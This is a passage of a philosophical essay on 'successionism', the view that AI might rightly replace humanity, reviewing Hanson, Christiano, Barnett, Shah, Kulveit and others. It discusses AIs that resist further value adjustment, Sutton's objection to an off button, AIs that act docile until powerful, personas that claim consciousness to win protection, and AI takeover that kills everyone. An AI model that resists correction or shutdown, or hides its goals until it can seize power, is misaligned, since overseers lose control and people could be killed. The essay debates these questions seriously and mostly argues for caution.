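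Panickssery would reply that she means descent by birth, and kinship in that sense does favour humans as such. But a descendant inherits, on average, only about a thousandth of her genome from any one ancestor ten generations back, so a preference for that descendant over an AI has to rest mainly on her being human. And if adopted children are kin, then upbringing can also make someone kin, and perhaps an AI could qualify.

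Hanson thinks people evolved to favour certain groups they could reproduce with, and now mistakenly favour any group whose rivals feel different enough. He treats this origin as a reason to distrust the preference, but it is a weak reason, because his own enthusiasm for a larger and faster-growing civilisation presumably has an evolutionary origin too.

Kinship does little to protect existing people. Hanson points out that human descendants might hide their intentions from earlier generations, then take their property and perhaps kill them.

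### Gradual change and consent

A change that would be terrible overnight might be acceptable over fifty generations, because each generation would have time to argue with its children about it. Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter, rather than the number of events that those involved live through. If AIs think fast enough, they could fit centuries of debate into a year, but people who think at human speed would still have only a year to object. That is a reason to slow the change down for those people's sake, and it would apply equally to a society of fast-thinking uploads.

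Even in human history, people have rarely consented to the changes that came after them. Peasants in 1500, for example, never agreed to the modern world, and each generation at most tolerated the next. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most of these changes had they understood what was coming.

If consenting to a change only means tolerating it, AIs could meet the standard too. A country might give them a few responsibilities, watch their conduct for thirty years, and then vote on whether to give them more. If consent requires informed agreement, most past changes in human values fail the standard as well. So requiring change to be gradual and consensual doesn't favour humans as such, and a suitably made AI could take part in it.

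### Not being killed

In the most feared AI scenario, everyone now alive dies. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* noticed that Hanson doesn't clearly list this among the differences between AIs and human descendants. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* summarized his reasoning this way: since future humans may not keep our values, we should be fairly content for "SquiggleBots" to murder us in the next decade. Another commenter explained that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat humanlike and to keep many of our traits. That forecast is about AIs' values, so it gives little comfort to someone who doesn't want to be killed.

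Hanson hopes that older minds could retire to the margins of the new world and live off their investments, though he grants that very fast change would make this far from certain. He thinks law and competition keep the peace today more than goodwill does. Carlsmith doubts that the law would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. One of his readers replied that AIs might never unite against humans, just as clever people have never united against everyone else. Another thought that a lack of unity among AIs would make little difference to us unless many of them were on our side.

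This ground corresponds to λ · s(w) in the earlier notation, the weight on people alive today who go on living. It would count equally against an AI that killed everyone and then built a paradise and against human heirs who did the same, so it doesn't favour humans as such. An AI that spared everyone could satisfy it and still use distant galaxies in ways we would find pointless.

Human descendants could let their values drift without reflection and kill their elders in a sudden revolution. AIs, by contrast, could think much as we do, keep our standards for improving values, and gain power slowly, with people's agreement and without harming anyone.

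| Ground | Human heirs | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited standards | No | Yes |
| Similar minds | Yes | Yes |
| Kinship by birth | Yes | No |
| Gradual change with consent | No | Yes |
| Not being killed | No | Yes |

Anyone who would still choose the human heirs gives kinship by birth more weight than the other grounds, including their own survival. Hanson would have a good case against such a person, but he has a much weaker one against someone who fears AI because they expect to die.

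### Lewis on choosing for later generations

Someone who fears that their descendants' values will drift could try to fix those values in advance. C. S. Lewis warned against this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagines a future age, perhaps the hundredth century, when people understand human nature well enough to give later generations whatever values they like. He calls the few people who make the choice the conditioners. Later generations may inherit wonderful machines, but the conditioners will already have decided how those machines will be used.

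Parents and teachers have always shaped the young. Lewis thought they used to hand on a morality they had to obey themselves, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The conditioners no longer believe in any such morality, and he compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith thinks AI might put people now alive in the conditioners' position. Coherent extrapolated volition would expand that group to include everyone alive, but it would still be tiny compared with the group it was choosing for. By Sagan's estimate, future people could outnumber people alive today by more than 60,000 to one.

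Carlsmith doesn't agree that shaping later values must be tyranny. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would love paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and creates Bob. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as anyone else, since everybody's character has causes and Bob still acts on his own reasons. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and rewiring her brain would be a very different act. But creating people with chosen values can still be wrong, even if they are all happy to exist, as when a dictator fills the future with loyal copies of himself.

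Training an AI may be more like rewiring Alice than like creating Bob. Developers adjust a system repeatedly, and at some point it may become a being that matters morally and doesn't want the next adjustment. Hanson complains that people demand more control over AIs than they would ever accept over most humans, and Lewis's worry supports him on this point.

Carlsmith wouldn't simply leave the future to nature, which also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. But he distinguishes between changing an AI's values so that it respects basic boundaries, such as not killing people, and continuing to change them until it wants exactly what we want. The first is much easier to justify, especially if there is no other safe and peaceful way to protect people. A generation that stopped at basic boundaries would protect itself without choosing everyone else's values, but it would have to accept that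 its successors, human or artificial, might build a world that seemed pointless to it.

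## An AI civilisation that shares humanlike values

It is harder to object to AIs replacing humanity if they are conscious, curious, varied and kind than if their world would seem pointless to us. Such AIs would make discoveries and hurry to tell their friends. They would tire of repetition, argue about music and keep one another company in bad times. Frankena's list would fit their lives at least as well as it fits ours.

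Yudkowsky's objections to hedonium and paperclips don't apply to this civilisation, because it has everything he said those futures lacked. Anyone who would still rather keep humans needs a different reason.

### Deserving concern and deserving the future

In 2018, five years before his dispute with Habryka, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be glad to hand the future to. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He first distinguished two properties that an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer in a way that matters, so people ought to treat it decently. Or it might have preferences that would be good to satisfy. A sadist has only the first property, so a doctor should set his broken leg, but nobody should want the universe to be the way he would like it.

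| | Its goals lead to a good future | Its goals lead to an empty or bad one |
|---|---|---|
| It can suffer or flourish | The civilisation described above | A conscious paperclip maker |
| It feels nothing | A machine that builds good lives for others | An unconscious paperclip maker |

Christiano thinks that whether an AI has good goals matters much more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because its goals determine what happens in every galaxy it reaches. He worries that compassionate people will rightly argue for caring about the welfare of AIs, and then come to accept whatever the AIs choose to do. Optimists picture AIs as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Developers will also be able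 to make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy. If the automated PepsiCo seemed more human than humans do, people who doubted it would look like moral monsters. He grants that too little sympathy is also a danger, since humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve it.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to achieve at least 90% of what humans could achieve with aligned AI. When he made himself guess, he estimated that unaligned AIs might recover 25% of the lost value by flourishing on their own terms, but he said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

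This definition mostly leaves out the people on Earth, as Christiano says. He asks whether we would appreciate what the successors did with all the other stars. The gamble would kill 800 million of today's eight billion people on average. A successor that wanted the Earth's atoms would kill everyone, but it could do as well with the distant galaxies as one that killed nobody. An AI could therefore be a good successor by the standard of U1, which adds up the worth of all lives, even if s(w), the number of people alive today who survive, fell to zero.

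### Swapping worlds

Many people who work on alignment told Christiano that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He answered with a thought experiment he calls completely insane. We simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before its people reach our stage of development, we show them the real world and give them control of it. They live in computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so they would soon overtake us.

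His reason for doing this is the golden rule. He wants to help people who can't repay him, largely because he would have wanted their help in their position. We would have power over the simulated people only because we got here first. If a hundred civilisations each have a 10% chance of destroying themselves when they build AI, and all keep control of their own worlds, ten perish on average. If they all hand control to simulated civilisations that don't face the danger, none of the worlds is lost. Each civilisation gives up its home, and others like it receive homes inside someone else's simulation.

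Selfish civilisations would undermine this arrangement by keeping their own worlds and accepting new ones as well. Christiano would therefore test the simulated people first and hand over only to those who would have done the same. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten attempts on average. A commenter added that the chosen civilisations must be just as careful about their own successors, because a civilisation that hands its world to anybody is no better than a random one. Another commenter thought that predicting an alien society might be as hard as aligning an AI. If simulated creatures can feel, each attempt would also make them suffer through a long history of predation and disease.

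Christiano's simulated people need not be human. He doubts that it would matter morally if their planet were 10% smaller than ours, or if programmers had arranged some of the accidents that led to intelligence. One reader replied that such a civilisation would be a good successor only because its values were close to ours, so in practice it would be aligned. That seems right, and the complexity of value would lead us to expect it.

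The swap also does less for existing people than it seems. Anna, who lives here, gives up her world and a simulated civilisation elsewhere receives one, so the swap preserves a kind of civilisation but not Anna herself. Christiano considers the worry that the swap could be a moral catastrophe because people would rather go on living in their own universe, but he is sceptical of it.

Even so, he thinks we should strongly prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that is probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can take as long as they like to decide what kind of future they want, and they can still hand over control to other minds afterwards.

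Suppose a good successor's future is worth 100, a human future 60 and a false successor's future 0, and there is an 80% chance that the successor is good. Handing over now is worth 80 on average. Checking first, and handing over only if the successor is good, is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, minus whatever is lost by waiting. In this example, people who expect to hand over eventually should therefore still want to check first, as long as waiting loses less than 12.

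### AIs that grow up on human culture

The AI successors Christiano describes have to evolve. But Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that the AIs companies actually build may turn out well enough, at least by total utilitarian standards.

He thinks AIs will probably be conscious. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness has apparently arisen more than once. Most theories of consciousness also appeal to ways of processing information that AIs could share. He doesn't expect AIs' preferences to be random, because they will learn from a vast amount of human writing about what is worth having. Even an odd goal could bring an AI satisfaction. It might enjoy getting a paperclip as a person might enjoy getting a luxury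 watch, and the person's wish isn't obviously nobler.

Barnett adds that humans would be poor rulers by utilitarian standards. Few of them want to fill the universe with happy minds. They prefer to leave wild habitats alone, however much the animals there suffer, and he thinks they most often create other conscious creatures to use them, for instance as food. He concludes that a total utilitarian has only weak reasons to prefer aligned AI.

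In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to Barnett's argument that most value would come from people or AIs who set out to create good lives, not from workers who happened to enjoy their jobs. Suppose a computer produces 1,000 units of value when it is used to create good lives, and 1 unit when it does ordinary work. A civilisation that uses 1% of its computing power for good lives and the rest for ordinary work then produces about eleven times as much value as one that uses it all for work. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018. He doubted that much good would come from an AI wanting to make something that happened to be conscious, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good.

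Greenblatt expects humans to do better than AIs at setting aside that 1%. In his reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he imagines selfish people bidding up the price of land on Earth to literally astronomical levels, but he expects more altruism from people who reflect heavily. He guesses that, by his lights, giving the future to other humans would reduce its value by a factor of 5 to 20, and giving it to unaligned AIs would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. In the middle of these ranges, human control is four or five times better. That is a strong preference, but the gap is much smaller than the one between a good future and a worthless one.

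Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them, including his own. An aligned AI gives his values a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so on average it gives his values a millionth of the weight.

The thousandfold difference depends on the AI drawing its values afresh, which Barnett doubts. If the AI also had a thousand sets of values but took half of them from humanity, it would have a one in two chance of sharing Shah's. It would then give them one part in two thousand on average, and human control would be only twice as good. Barnett also replied, much as Hanson does, that each new human generation draws its values afresh too. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a culture 500 years ago. Shah said that he would be very unhappy if later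 generations glorified war and slavery, but that he shares far more background with them than with an AI.

Late in the exchange, it became clear that Barnett and Shah had different AIs in mind. Barnett was thinking of an AI like an employee who doesn't share the employer's exact goals but is docile and fits into the culture. Shah answered that if developers managed to produce AIs like that, he would call it fairly successful alignment. Barnett's case is plausible for such AIs, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that behaved like an employee only until it had enough power to stop.

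Barnett thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he rejects attachment to the species itself as speciesist. But he also thinks concern for existing people counts against a long delay, because they are already dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would end those deaths, which is a very large assumption, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million more deaths, equal to 7.5% of the people now alive. The delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. Barnett cites the economist Chad Jones, whose models can justify risks as high as one in three under some assumptions about how much people value wealth and longer lives, but only much smaller risks under others.

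This argument is about how to keep living people alive. It does not support replacing them, and Barnett himself says that alignment is clearly valuable from their point of view.

A commenter suggested that even total utilitarians should support alignment, because humans could hand over to AIs later if that turned out to be best. Barnett replied that keeping the option is useful only to someone who expects humans to use it well. In the earlier example, suppose people had only an even chance of handing over to a successor they knew to be good. Checking first would then be worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, less than the 80 from handing over immediately. Christiano's reason for waiting therefore depends on a fair amount of trust in human reflection.

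### What a resemblance in behaviour can show

Recent AI models can discuss loyalty or grief much as a thoughtful person would. This is some evidence for Barnett's view, because a model that had learned nothing of human values could not do it. But a model could know what people value without sharing those values, and developers also train their models to be pleasant.

Suppose a new model has an even chance of caring about people, and a model that cares behaves kindly in 95% of tests. If training rewards kind behaviour in every model, one that doesn't care might behave kindly in 90% of tests. A kind response then raises the chance that the model cares from 50% to 51%. If models that didn't care behaved kindly in only 10% of tests, the same response would raise it to 90%. Kind behaviour is stronger evidence of caring when it would be harder to produce without caring. Barnett observed that the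 market favours AIs that are "inhumanly altruistic and kind", and Shah replied that this was a pretty good example of how they would differ from humans.

What models say about themselves is also a poor guide to whether they feel anything. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) describes opposite pressures on AI personas, the characters a model can adopt. Unmoderated personas spread if they can get people to protect them or give them resources, and claiming to be conscious helps them do this. Companies want their products to seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. In both cases, what the persona says depends on what makes the persona successful, and would probably be the same whether or not the model felt anything.

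Shah gave a reason to doubt that today's training methods produce pleasure and pain. An animal must learn and act with the same brain, and pain may exist because it helps the animal learn from its mistakes as it acts. In ordinary AI training, an outside procedure measures the model's errors and adjusts the model, which never receives the measurement as an input. Shah put perhaps a 20% chance on some explanation of this kind being right, so it doesn't refute Barnett. A better experiment might be to train a model on text that never mentions feelings and see whether it describes some anyway, though removing every trace of them would be very hard.

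A model that sincerely shared our values in ordinary life might still do something terrible if it controlled a galaxy, because values that agree in familiar situations can diverge in extreme ones, a problem known as extremal Goodhart. Helping someone with homework or a divorce doesn't test what an AI would build if nobody could stop it.

Carlsmith is less worried about this in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He grants that alien motives are a problem for some systems, and that humanlike motives with minor flaws could be too. But he thinks developers should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely. These AIs mainly need a firm motive to reject any option that involves going rogue, and he expects this to leave much more room for error. This helps people who want to use AI, but not people who want AI to succeed us. A successor would have nobody's instructions to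 follow, so everything would depend on its long-term goals.

### The search for a worthy successor

People now make this argument well beyond online forums. Daniel Faggella, the interviewer to whom Yudkowsky said he would trade humanity for good successors, promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

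Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame that humanity carries now, and said AI might carry it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. The comparison doesn't quite support replacing humanity, because one torch can light another without going out. He would also need to argue that there aren't enough resources for both humans and AI, and even then a very small share would be enough to sustain humanity.

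The former congressman Brad Carson argued at the same event that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Vox reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to a merger of humans and AI that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said that humans need not survive at all, since AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. This is a very low standard, because a library that outlasted its readers would also meet it.

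Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, has a wider range of guests than the symposium might suggest. In *Martin Rees*, the British cosmologist argues that we should step aside if the AIs are conscious. By Christiano's distinction, consciousness is too weak a condition, since a conscious paperclip maker would meet it. In *Scott Aaronson*, the computer scientist discusses AI that would help human values evolve without replacing them. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith describes a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly. Such a successor could consist largely of people alive today.

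Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". But few people who object to mass killing do so because of DNA. If an AI killed everyone but preserved human DNA, the victims would lose just as much. The comparison with children also overlooks the parents, who may hope their child will surpass them but do not usually expect the child to kill them.

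Andrew Critch coined the name "successionism" for such views. Vox and *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 essay against them from the blog No Set Gauge, both describe their growing influence among people close to AI development. Vox reports that they are becoming highly influential, while the essay says that successionists still seem few. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery worries that a large part of the AI safety community would also accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI, so the disagreement is not only about recklessness.

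### Why the idea appeals, and whether it is true

Kulveit offers an explanation of why successionism spreads. People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Many also feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves both discomforts, because it lets the builders see a possible disaster as progress and themselves as heroes. The belief draws on older ideas, such as the widening of moral concern to new groups, or the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children".

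None of this shows that the belief is false, and Kulveit says he sets aside whether it is true in most of the essay. One commenter called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and thought someone could write a very similar essay about why people believe in AI doom. Kulveit agreed that he had overlapping concerns about that belief. His explanation gives AI developers a good reason to distrust an argument they find comforting. It has less force for a philosopher like Shiller, who would accept his own replacement and isn't building anything that would let him see himself as a hero.

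Kulveit makes his direct arguments in an appendix. The most useful is that even if some form of succession might be desirable one day, it doesn't follow that the forms we are likely to get if nobody intervenes would be good. Successionists tend to conflate these two claims. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before making such a decision. He also warns against mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for moral progress. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had already led people to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights.

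*Alignment and succession* distinguishes two kinds of successionism. In one, humans give up steering the future. In the other, they give up being the ones whose experiences give the future its worth. These correspond roughly to the roles of specifier and bearer, though the first kind also covers day-to-day government.

In the essay's main example, a walker in a wood meets a "forest successionist" who offers to replace the trees with greener plastic ones and the birds with drones. When the walker mentions the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves, he promises to build more intense versions of those too. She can't list everything she loves about the forest, so she can't be sure what the replacement would leave out.

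This complexity in a wood's value is a good argument against replacing it with plastic trees. A commenter responded by describing a better forest that is also alive, with redwood-sized trees that hold gardens in their branches, glowing mushrooms that light the paths, and no mosquitoes. The commenter also pointed out that the present forests of the eastern United States are already replacements, since loggers cleared nearly all of the originals and a fungus wiped out the great chestnuts. A follower of Cohen could still oppose cutting down an old wood to make room for the better forest, but could no longer object that the new one lacked something.

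### The objections that remain

The same thing happens when the replacement is a civilisation. The table compares three possible successors.

| Objection | Paperclip makers kill everyone | A flourishing AI civilisation kills everyone | A flourishing AI civilisation inherits after the last human has died of old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future lacks what humans value | Yes | No | No |
| Existing people lose their lives | Yes | Yes | No |
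| Someone violates people's rights | Yes | Yes | Only if force or trickery stopped the births |
| The successor may not be what it seems | Hardly matters | Yes | Yes |

Even a kind civilisation could belong in the middle column if it wanted there to be good lives but did not care whose they were. People who hope that a worthy successor would spare them should therefore include kindness towards existing creatures in what they require of it.

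In Vox, Samuel makes the appeal to existing people. She asks who the more valuable species would be more valuable to, since value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This gives humans a reason to refuse, as Williams's loyalty does, but the AIs will be valuable to themselves too. She also accepts that humans have always changed, and that a humanism that values people only as they are now gives us no way to decide which changes to welcome.

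Rights give humans a firmer claim, since rights don't depend on who is more valuable. *Alignment and succession* defends a certain territoriality, in which people may keep their part of the universe and go on living there even if somebody has proved that another use of it would be better. A commenter asked why AIs shouldn't then claim the whole reachable universe as their territory. The answer has to be that a right to one's own home doesn't include a right to anyone else's, and this limits humans as well. Forethought proposes a settlement along these lines, in which current human values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. It resembles Bostrom's suggestion that humans keep the Milky Way, and it would leave both sides with far more than they could need for a very long time.

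AIs that are moral patients would have claims of their own before any such settlement. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create such AIs, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating them. Carson's proposal to keep AI as a tool is decent if the AI feels nothing, but a conscious tool with wishes of its own would be more like a servant who can't resign. Someone who wants AI to remain a tool therefore has a reason not to build the conscious and curious minds that Faggella hopes for.

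The complexity of value can still support only one objection, that the successor may not have humanlike values. If a good future needs many separate things, anyone checking the successor has to check for all of them. Suppose there are 100, and tests show a 99% chance that the successor has each one. If those chances are independent, the chance that it has all 100 is only about 37%. Kulveit adds that some of what we value may be too subtle to put into words, in which case a checklist would miss it. But a mind that learned its values from human culture would probably acquire many of them together, so the chances would not be independent and the true figure could be much higher.

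This reason for caution applies only while the doubt remains. In the earlier example, checking was worth 12 points more than handing over at once because there was a 20% chance of a false successor. If that chance fell to zero, checking would gain nothing, and anyone who had opposed replacement purely out of caution would have to support it.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines a gentler way for AI to replace humanity. Someone in the future has lived for years with an AI called Claude 17, finds it compassionate, poetic and wise, and would rather leave the world to it than to any child they might have. Nobody has died early, and there may be little doubt by then about what Claude 17 is like. If everyone came to feel this way without pressure or deceit, humanity would end, and only people who wanted humans to exist after them would have reason to object.
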